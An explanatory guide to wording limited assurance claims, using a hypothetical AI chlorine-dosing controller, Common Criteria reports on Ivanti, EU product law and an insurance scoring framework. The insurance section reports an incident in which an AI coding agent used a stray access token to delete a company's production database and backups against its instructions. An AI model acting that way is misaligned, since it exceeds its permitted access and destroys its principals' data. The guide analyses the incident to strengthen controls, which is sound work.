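In Canada, a Common Criteria certificate must come with a certification report and a description of the evaluated security properties, according to the Communications Security Establishment's *Certified products*. This rule is sensible but not sufficient, since Connect Secure had both documents too. The limits have to appear wherever the claim does, including on the front page, in a public register and in the vendor's brochure. An annex can hold the detail. To check a draft, an assessor can copy the claim into an email and see whether the copied text includes the limits.

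A register may have room for only about 40 words. The assessor should write this short version of the statement rather than leave it to the vendor's sales staff.

Plant owners may reasonably object that a list of untested equipment helps attackers. The assessor can issue a public version that names only the kind of gap, such as "one supplier's systems", and give the full version to the people who rely on it. The assessor should state in the public version that some information has been left out. The inspector general did this with the Ivanti advisory, in which passages about the NSA directive are blacked out and a footnote explains why.

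### Stating confidence

An assessor satisfied with the water plant may want to add "We are 95% confident in this statement." In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such a figure and found it hard to justify.

In Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, the assessor first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the evidence and stated assumptions. The assessor then looks for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, and either answers them or records them as remaining doubts. The assessor uses probabilities only after the argument has passed these checks.

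The example was a small part of an invented safety case for an AI model that might enable new kinds of cyberattack. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This required the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within one more. The argument had seven parts: a piece of evidence for each of the three steps, an assumption that each piece was relevant, and an assumption that the steps would follow each other without delay.

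If all seven parts are necessary and independent, the probability that the claim is true is the product of their probabilities. For 95% overall, with each part equally likely to be true, each needs a probability p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

The researchers doubted that anyone could justify 99.3% for parts like these, which rest largely on expert judgement about the future. With lower illustrative values, between 0.6 and 0.9, the product was 0.17. A more cautious method subtracts every doubt from 1. Here the doubts added up to 1.5, so the result was below zero, which counts as no confidence.

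Claims about the water plant's March model depend on four people doing their jobs. If each has a 95% chance of doing so all month, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The assessor therefore can't apply a 95% figure from the dosing tests to the whole statement, because that figure accounts only for chance variation in the sample.

It also helps to keep the number in a claim separate from confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and such forecasts are right 19 times in 20, the 19 in 20 describes the forecaster's record, not tomorrow's weather. "The dose is within limits for 999 minutes in every 1,000" is likewise a claim about the plant, separate from how confident anyone should be that it is true.

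The multiplication penalises thoroughness, because an assessor who notices a fifth assumption gets a lower score than one who overlooks it. It also treats the parts as independent, which they rarely are, and gives no credit when two different kinds of evidence support the same point. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute figures. In a set of interviews that the researchers cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. The researchers also had language models play a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

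The figures are more useful for comparing two versions of an argument. If the waterworks removes the vendor's modem instead of relying on the maintenance manager to keep it unplugged, three assumptions remain and the 81% rises to about 86%. Neither number means much on its own, but the comparison shows that removing equipment can strengthen the statement more than adding another page of argument.

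The statement should give numbers only for things somebody measured. For everything else, the assessor can write down the most serious remaining doubt and what would prove the conclusion wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar "sentencing statement", in which the evaluator personally declares, among other things, what doubts they explored and what evidence could disprove the claim. At the water plant, the assessor might write, "Our main doubt is whether three weeks of records represent a sudden thaw. If the dose leaves its limits for more than five minutes, we were wrong."

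Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the chance of failure, because people take more risks when they hear only the chance of success. For example, "within limits for 999 minutes in every 1,000", as an average, allows about 45 minutes outside the limits in a 31-day month, possibly all on the same night.

### "None found" and "none exist"

In the 2024 validation report, the evaluators "did not discover any issues" with Connect Secure. The last search was on 6 February, and the fifth flaw became public on 8 February. The sentence was presumably true, but a reader on 23 February could easily have taken it to mean that the product had no known flaws. The 2025 report is better in this respect because it gives the search date in the same sentence as the result.

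The evaluators had also looked only for "obvious" flaws. In the 2024 report, NIAP defines an obvious flaw as one that the evaluators discover while doing their work, so by definition they can't miss one. In the 2025 report, NIAP defines it as a flaw that is easy to exploit with little understanding, skill or equipment, so someone else could check whether the evaluators missed any.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to safety cases that present an AI system as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it before release. Their comparison is with aircraft engines, which are safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one part of the argument. An assessor can apply this to individual sentences:

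| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A database search | "On 19 March, the US National Vulnerability Database listed no flaw in this version" | "There are no known vulnerabilities" |
| Ten days of attempted attacks | "Two testers found no way to change the dose" | "The controller is resistant to attack" |
| Measurement of the pump | "With solution of up to 100 grams a litre, the pump can't deliver more than 3 kilograms of chlorine an hour" | "An overdose is impossible" |

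"No known vulnerabilities" is inadequate as an assurance claim because vulnerability databases have gaps. "No evidence of tampering" is worse, because it would be true even if nobody had checked.

### The statement for the water plant

A poor statement might read:

> After a comprehensive assessment, we are highly confident that the AI dosing system is safe, secure and resilient against reasonable threats. The system has no vulnerabilities. We assume that appropriate security measures will remain in place. This assessment excludes zero-day attacks, sophisticated attackers, insider threats and third-party systems, and we accept no liability for any resulting loss.

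The last sentence could cover a forgotten modem, a shared password, a mistyped dose and a mislabelled batch of training data, so the waterworks can't tell which of these the assessor looked at or what to do about the others.

For the corrected version, suppose the waterworks has fitted the low-flow trip and now requires a second person to approve any manual dose other than 1 mg/L. The assessor has also spent two days reviewing the twelve people's access. The left-hand columns below form the statement, dated 22 March 2027, and the right-hand columns explain the wording.

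**The claims**

| Statement | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| "Claim 1: With the model delivered on 1 March, the controller keeps the chlorine dose between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L | Gives limits that a measurement could show to be false, and names one model |
| while the flow is between 900 and 1,100 cubic metres an hour. | Uses a condition the plant already measures |
| In the 21 days to 21 March, the dose was outside these limits for 6 minutes in total and never for more than 2 minutes at a time. | Reports failures, and how long they lasted. There is no confidence level, because neighbouring minutes are too alike to count as separate tests |
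| Claim 1 ends when anyone installs another model, and on 1 April at the latest. | Ties the claim to the model the assessor tested |
| Claim 2: Nobody can raise the dose above 4 mg/L through the control system, whatever account, model or method of attack they use, | Limits the harm without needing to know the attack path |
| as long as the chlorine solution contains no more than 100 grams a litre and the flow falls by no more than 10 cubic metres an hour each second. | States the two conditions behind the pump and trip calculations |
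| Claim 2 sets no minimum dose. | Stops readers from treating it as protection against untreated water |
| We tested the pump and the trip on 18 March. Claim 2 ends when anyone works on either, and on 18 March 2028 at the latest. | Lets this claim outlast the March model |
| Claim 1 depends on four people, who have agreed in writing. The shift supervisor calibrates the chlorine sensor weekly, the stores manager tests each chlorine delivery, the maintenance manager keeps the vendor's modem unplugged except during approved work, and the process engineer installs no new model before 1 April. Claim 2 depends only on the stores manager." | Gives each assumption an owner who can keep it true, and shows which claim fails if one of them doesn't |

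**Limit 1: undiscovered attack routes**

| Statement | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| "We do not claim that the controller has no undiscovered attack route, | Excludes undiscovered routes of every kind, but not published flaws, which the assessor could look up |
| because no test could show that. | Explains that more money wouldn't close this gap |
| From 8 to 19 March, two testers with the design documents tried 14 different approaches through the router, the operator screens and the PLC. None moved the dose outside its limits. | Counts approaches, not repeated attempts, and lists where the testers looked |
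| The operations manager has accepted the risk of a route they missed. | Names someone with authority to spend money on it |
| Claim 2 limits an overdose by any such route. Nothing we tested limits an under-dose. | Includes the compensation that is missing |
| Claim 1 ends early if the vendor or a government agency publishes a flaw that would let a remote attacker control the installed router, controller or PLC." | Describes something the waterworks can watch for |

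**Limit 2: authorised insiders**

| Statement | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| "Claim 1 does not cover two people with control access acting together, or a second person who approves a change without reading it. Neither claim covers anyone who tampers with the equipment by hand. | Replaces "insider threats" with three cases |
| We cannot rule out collusion. We did not have time to test for unread approvals or check who holds keys to the pump room. | Separates what is impossible from what the waterworks could still pay for |
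| On 16 and 17 March, we compared all twelve people's access with their duties. We also tried to set a dose other than 1 mg/L with one account, from every screen and at the PLC. The system refused each time. | Supports a useful claim about a single insider |
| The operations manager has accepted these risks. | Covers all three cases, including the keys |
| Claim 2 limits an overdose through the control system, but not one by hand. | Keeps the pump limit from sounding stronger than it is |
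| Claim 1 ends early if anyone switches off second approval or gives another person control access." | Uses events that appear in the plant's records |

**Limit 3: failures outside the boundary**

| Statement | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| "We did not examine the vendor's training server and staff, or the historian's records. | Names the items, where "third-party systems" would also have excluded the router |
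| The vendor has not given us permission, and our contract covered control equipment only. | Gives a separate reason for each gap, both of which somebody could remove |
| We confirmed that the March model came from the vendor and ran it on 400 sets of recorded conditions. It requested no dose outside the limits. An unusual input could still make it do so. | Puts the weakness of the test next to its result |
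| The waterworks carries the risk. It has asked the vendor to share the cost of any training error, and the vendor has not replied. | Leaves the unfinished negotiation visible |
| Claim 2 limits an overdose from a bad model. Operators can also return to a fixed dose of 1 mg/L, which they last practised on 12 March. | Lists a fallback that somebody has tried recently |
| Claim 1 ends early if the vendor reports an error in the data behind the March model." | Gives the waterworks a reason to require such reports in its contract |

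If the assessor wants a liability notice, it goes in a separate paragraph after all this.

The corrected statement is many times longer than the poor one, and some readers will want one line. For a register, the assessor could write: "Chlorine dosing, March 2027 model: 0.5 to 1.5 mg/L, valid to 1 April. Maximum 4 mg/L through the control system. Not covered: vendor's training, historian records, undiscovered attacks, staff collusion, approvals given without reading, tampering by hand."

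The dates also show that Claim 1 is valid for only ten days after the assessor signs it, because the tests took up most of the model's month. Readers could not see this in the poor version.

### Recurring faults

Some faults are common enough to look for in any draft:

| Fault | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined attacker | "Resists reasonable threats" | "Resisted two testers who had published tools, no password and ten days" |
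| Assumption without an owner | "Operators will keep backups up to date" | "The IT manager restores the PLC program from backup every month and records the result" |
| Exclusion broader than its reason | "We exclude insiders because we cannot predict behaviour" | "We did not judge anyone's intentions. We did test what each person can do alone" |
| Undated search | "A search found no vulnerabilities" | The date, the database, the search terms and the versions |
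| Attacker stronger than the test | A list of threats from skilled attackers, after a search for easy flaws | The strength of attacker that the testers actually imitated |

"Sophisticated" is a particularly unhelpful word in an exclusion, because after a break-in almost anyone can describe the attacker that way. A statement that excludes sophisticated attackers may therefore exclude every successful attack. Describing the attacker's access, tools and time avoids this problem, because investigators can compare those details with what happened.

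A mismatch between the stated attacker and the testing done is harder to spot, because the two descriptions may be pages apart. Both Ivanti validation reports list threats from attackers of "enhanced-basic" skill, one class above the lowest, although the evaluators looked only for obvious flaws. A buyer who read only the list of threats would have overestimated how thoroughly the evaluators searched.

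If an exclusion removes a product's main function, wording further down will not correct the impression the title gives. If NIAP had issued the 2024 certificate for "the administration functions of Ivanti Connect Secure", few buyers would have thought it covered the VPN.

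## Judging, relying on and renewing a limited statement

Before relying on a statement like the water plant's, a reader should check how much of the risk it leaves out, whether the people it names have accepted their responsibilities, whether a supplier's document passes the same risk back, and whether the claim has changed since the tests. Checking in this order saves work, because a statement that leaves out most of the risk needs no further checking.

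### How much risk the exclusions leave

Suppose the excluded events carry 80% of the risk of a harmful dose, and the plant's controls reduce the rest by 90%. The total falls by

0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, or 18%

and 82% of the risk remains. "Our controls reduce the assessed risk by 90%" would still be true. Halving the excluded risk would achieve more than twice as much, since 0.80 × 0.50 is 40%.

Nobody can measure the 80%, but a reader can work backwards from the decision. Suppose the council that owns the waterworks will accept the AI controller only if the controls remove at least half of the total risk. If excluded events carry a share x of that risk and the controls remove 90% of the rest, they remove 0.9 × (1 − x) of the total, which equals 0.5 when x is about 0.44. The council then only has to judge whether the excluded events carry more than 44% of the risk. They almost certainly do if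 the statement leaves out the vendor, everyone with a password and every undiscovered flaw.

The answer can differ between two harms in the same statement. Claim 2 in the plant's corrected statement caps the dose at 4 mg/L, so tampering by hand is the main excluded cause that could still produce a severe overdose. This makes the statement useful to a hospital's dialysis unit, where chlorine in the water can injure patients. Nothing the assessor tested limits an under-dose, so a reader worried about infection has only Claim 1, which lasts ten days.

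### Owners and suppliers

Four people at the plant have agreed in writing to keep the assumptions true. A reader can phone one of them and ask when they last did the work they agreed to do, and what they would do if they found a problem. The stores manager is the best person to call, because both claims depend on the test of each chlorine delivery. If the manager says "the new assistant usually does that", the manager has signed for the assumption but is not actually looking after it.

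A risk can also go unchecked because each party leaves it to another. Suppose the vendor's report makes customers responsible for the records they upload, while the plant's assessor assumes that the vendor checks its training data. Each document looks reasonable by itself, but nobody checks the records. To find such gaps, a reader can make a table with a row for each risk and a column for each document, including the insurance policy, and look for rows in which every document assigns the risk to somebody else.

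In the corrected statement, the waterworks accepts the risk of bad training records, which removes the circularity. But accepting the risk doesn't prevent bad records, and still nobody checks them.

### Has the claim changed since the tests?

Genuine evidence can support a different claim from the one on the front page. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a way to detect this. It defines a sandbox as a bounded test environment with instruments to record what happens, and lists fifteen properties that a claim may depend on, such as realistic timing or a realistic network. A reviewer grades each property as absent, weak, moderate or strong for the claim. The claim then gets the lowest grade among the properties it requires.

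One of their examples is a cyberattack detector tested on SWaT, a water-treatment test bed with real controllers. The test bed records events, contains the attacks and represents the network well. It provides weak evidence about which attacks another plant would face and whether the detector would work there. The claim "the detector protects our water plant" therefore gets a weak grade, although "the detector found the recorded attacks on this test bed" could get a strong one.

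To get a better grade by falsifying evidence, someone would have to falsify it for every property with the lowest grade. Deleting those properties from the list is much easier and leaves every log authentic. Singh and colleagues treat an altered scope as corruption of the argument, which a separate review of the scope has to catch. They also warn that omitting failed scenarios from a final report can change what the result appears to cover.

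At the water plant, the assessor ran the March model on 400 sets of recorded conditions. Suppose the test plan had listed 430. If the missing 30 had flows below 900 cubic metres an hour, the claim already excludes them. But if they were the nights on which the model requested 1.8 mg/L, somebody has changed the claim to fit the results. A reader can check for this by comparing the report with a test plan dated before the tests and asking the reason for each difference.

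Narrowing a claim can also be legitimate. Because of the low-flow trip and the pump's maximum output, Claim 2 no longer depends on the model's behaviour. The waterworks changed the equipment, not just the list of required properties. Singh and colleagues accept such narrowing only if the safeguard is independent of the AI and has its own evidence. Deciding which properties a claim needs still takes judgement, and two competent reviewers could disagree. The lowest grade sets only an upper limit on the strength of the claim, so strong grades for every property don't prove it.

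A reader may accept a conclusion without accepting the reasons for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. A conclusion that rests on limited capability needs to be reassessed as soon as a more capable model arrives, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

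### What manufacturers cannot exclude

A disclaimer mainly affects the people who agreed to it. If the water plant is in the European Union, several European laws give manufacturers duties that a disclaimer can't remove.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, manufacturers must not sell products with digital elements if the products have known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also handle new flaws during a support period, normally at least five years. A vendor can't avoid these duties by writing "all vulnerabilities are excluded". An undiscovered flaw does not in itself breach the rule about known ones, but the manufacturer must handle it once it learns of it, so the exclusion for unknown flaws no longer covers that flaw.

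The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers can't use a contract to limit their liability to people injured by a defective product. If a defect in the controller lets a hacker overdose the water, the hacker's role doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to a resident who falls ill. The resident still has to show that the product was defective, although the directive eases the burden of proof in some cases.

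Vendors have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though member states may restrict it. This is much narrower than an exclusion for zero-days, because a flaw can be unknown to the vendor and still be discoverable. A vendor would probably struggle to use the defence for a flaw that a widely available AI tool can find.

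The directive protects individuals and doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes. So the vendor can still limit what it owes the waterworks for lost production or a ruined pump, subject to ordinary contract law.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires "protection against corruption" for machinery. Connecting another device must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software. Where the circumstances call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. If the vendor sells the pump and controller as one machine, it can't simply declare tampering out of scope.

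Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. An operator with a valid password doesn't fit that description very well. But the article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, which could cover the historian's records no matter who alters them.

The chlorine controller may not count as high-risk. The Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, whether AI has a safety function depends on the provider's intended purpose, and automation or performance optimisation alone doesn't qualify. A vendor who markets the controller as a way to save chlorine might argue that it isn't high-risk, even though under-dosing can make people ill. The waterworks should get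 the vendor's classification in writing.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational-safety rules in Europe, explains that the amendment excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems. A machine's manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the Act.

The dates make a large difference to a controller that the vendor sells to the plant in February 2027:

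| Law | Applies from | Effect on that controller |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, through national law | Covered |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Covered if sold as part of a machine |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Reporting only, unless someone substantially modifies it after the second date |
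| AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems | Not covered at first |

The AI Act's deadline was originally 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose deadline moved, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

Some systems may stay outside the AI Act for much longer. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported, while the delay was still a proposal, that systems already on the market would have to comply only after a significant modification. It also reported a separate 2030 deadline for those intended for public authorities. It is unclear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant modification. For systems that have been through the Act's conformity assessment,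 changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty already helps the plant because it also covers older products. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and inform affected users. The waterworks can make such a warning one of the events that end Claim 1.

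### What remains with the operator and the assessor

The operator's duties stay the same whatever the vendor and the assessor exclude. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, most medium-sized and large drinking-water suppliers have to manage the security of their supply chain and control staff access. An assessor may have good reasons to leave both out of a statement, but the waterworks then has to cover them another way. Vendors can also limit how customers use a product, and once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, operators of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions limit the controller to flows between 900 and 1,100 cubic metres an hour, running it at 600 could put the waterworks in breach.

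The Product Liability Directive is aimed at manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain rather than assessors. In common-law countries, a third party suing an assessor usually has to show that the assessor owed them a duty of care. English courts have been reluctant to find such a duty for financial loss. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who had relied on the audit to buy shares. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), it held that a ship classification society owed no duty to the owners of cargo that sank after a surveyor allowed a damaged ship to sail.

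Courts are more willing to protect people who suffer injuries than those who only lose money. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. A notice barring third parties from relying on the statement may therefore defeat a claim by a bank that lent money to the waterworks, but it gives much less protection against a claim by a poisoned resident.

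### How an insurer might read the limits

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called CER for losses that arise through an organisation's own AI. It has three scores, each from 0 to 3. C, for control boundary, measures how firmly the AI is restricted by means other than instructions. E measures whether the organisation could reconstruct what happened, and R measures whether insurance would cover the loss.

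The C score is the lowest of the scores for three ways a system can fail: a legitimate user misuses it, the model misbehaves with no attacker, or an outsider manipulates it. Leung and colleagues use the lowest because a control that works against one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

They apply this to a reported incident at PocketOS, a software company that serves car-rental businesses. In April 2026, an AI coding agent found an access token meant for other work and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had instructions not to touch production, but no technical control stopped it, so C is 0. E is 2 because the records seem good enough to reconstruct the event. In the framework, a system with a C of 0 is "unbounded" however good its records and insurance are.

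The framework covers generative and agentic AI, so it needs some stretching to fit a dosing controller. An insurer might score C for the corrected statement roughly like this:

| Way the system could fail | Overdose above 4 mg/L | Under-dose |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a legitimate user | 1: pump limit tested, but nobody has checked who holds keys to the pump room | 1: second approval tested, but the pump room has the same gap |
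| Model misbehaviour | 2: pump and trip limit the dose | 0: nothing stops the model from requesting no chlorine |
| Outside manipulation | 2: pump and trip limit the dose | 1: testers failed to get in, but nothing limits someone who does |
| C score (lowest) | 1 | 0 |

Reporting the lowest score instead of an average keeps the zero visible and shows the waterworks where to spend money. Another penetration test wouldn't improve either result, but controlling the pump-room keys could raise the overdose score to 2. To raise the under-dosing score, the waterworks would first need something like the separate chlorine analyser and automatic outlet valve.

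Contracts also affect the C score. Leung and colleagues see a weakness in the customer's control boundary if reconstructing a loss depends on vendor records that the contract doesn't require the vendor to keep and hand over. A vendor's disclaimer of liability also weakens the boundary, because it could stop an insurer that has paid the waterworks from recovering the money from the vendor. The vendor's contract terms could therefore raise the customer's premium.

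Leung and colleagues consider a risk ready to pass to an insurer only if C, E and R are all at least 2. They chose that threshold themselves and have not tested the framework on a large set of insurance claims. The scores also depend on what the customer reports, so a customer could keep only the favourable records. The rule about the weakest failure is still a sensible way to read an assurance statement, whether or not insurers adopt the rest of the framework.

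### Expiry dates and triggers

A statement needs both a fixed expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. Triggers work only if somebody notices the event, and the expiry date limits the damage when nobody does. Each trigger should also end only the claims whose evidence it undermines:

| Event | Who should notice | Claim affected | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model, or new limits on what it may request | Process engineer | 1 | Tests of the model |
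| A new connection, such as a modem or cloud service | Maintenance manager | 1, and 2 if it reaches the trip | The trace back from the harm |
| Someone gains control access | Operations manager | 1 | The comparison of access with duties |
| An assumption's owner leaves | Operations manager | 1, and 2 if it is the stores manager | Written acceptance by the successor |
| Someone discloses a relevant flaw | IT manager | 1 | The flaw search, and tests of any fix |
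| Attackers' capability jumps | Operations manager, at a quarterly review | 1 | The attempted attacks, with current tools |
| Work on the pump or the trip | Maintenance manager | 2 | Measurement of the pump and a test of the trip |

A jump in attackers' capability is the hardest trigger to write because they improve all the time. The waterworks could tie it to a public event, such as a government agency reporting that an AI model has completed an industrial attack that no model had completed before. At the recent rate of progress, such reports may come every few months, so the plant needs a quick first response as well as a full repeat of the tests.

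After a jump in attackers' capability, unexploited flaws already on file are a good place to begin a review. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from CSEC, Sweden's certification body for IT security, requires Common Criteria evaluators to report flaws beyond the reach of the attacker they tested for only if an attacker one class stronger could exploit them. These are the flaws most likely to have come within reach. Evaluators may never have recorded flaws that needed an attacker two classes stronger, so a short list offers only limited reassurance.

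Under the same note, evaluators should search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more pass between their search and the final technical report on the evaluation. atsec describes a similar limit in the US programme, where the search can be no more than 30 days old when the product goes on the public list. A search may not be safe to rely on for the full 30 days. The Ivanti search, for example, was out of date within two days.

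CSEC also wants evaluators to search for flaws in components outside the evaluated part if customers can't easily replace them, or if the product depends on a particular version. At the water plant, that would include the operating system the controller runs on. The end of a vendor's support should also be a trigger, since nobody will fix flaws found after that. atsec reports that the US programme now removes certified products from its list when their support ends.

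If a strict trigger ends the claim whenever the waterworks installs a security patch, the waterworks has a reason to put off patching. It would be better to suspend the claim when the patch goes in and restore it once the assessor has repeated the affected tests, say within 14 days. The assessor should mark the claim as suspended in the register so that readers don't rely on it in the meantime.

### The plant's monthly retraining

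Claim 1 covers only the last ten days of March, because the tests take three weeks. If every new model goes live on delivery, the plant will run without a valid Claim 1 for about two-thirds of the year.

Running the old and new models in parallel would close most of that gap. From 1 April, the April model would receive live readings and calculate doses while the March model kept control of the pump. If the April model passed its tests, it would take over on 22 April under a new statement. That statement would last until the May model took over on 22 May. Each model would take control of the pump three weeks later than it does now. The assessor would have to extend the March claim to 22 April, after checking that the March model still performed well on April's water.

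Parallel running can't show how the water would respond to the new model, because the chlorine sensor measures water that the old model dosed. The assurance claim therefore has weaker evidence behind it for the first few days after each change. An engineer could review the doses daily during that time and be ready to switch back to the old model.

Most of the other evidence can remain valid for more than a month. The results of the attempted attacks, for instance, could remain valid for perhaps six months if no trigger occurs. The search for published flaws needs to be repeated each month, which should take an hour or two. The search from 19 March will be out of date by 22 April, when it will be 34 days old.

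Sooner or later a new model will fail its tests while the old one is near the end of its extension. The waterworks should decide in advance that if neither model has a valid claim, operators will switch to the fixed dose of 1 mg/L, as they practised on 12 March. Without that rule, the easiest option when a claim lapses is to leave the AI running.
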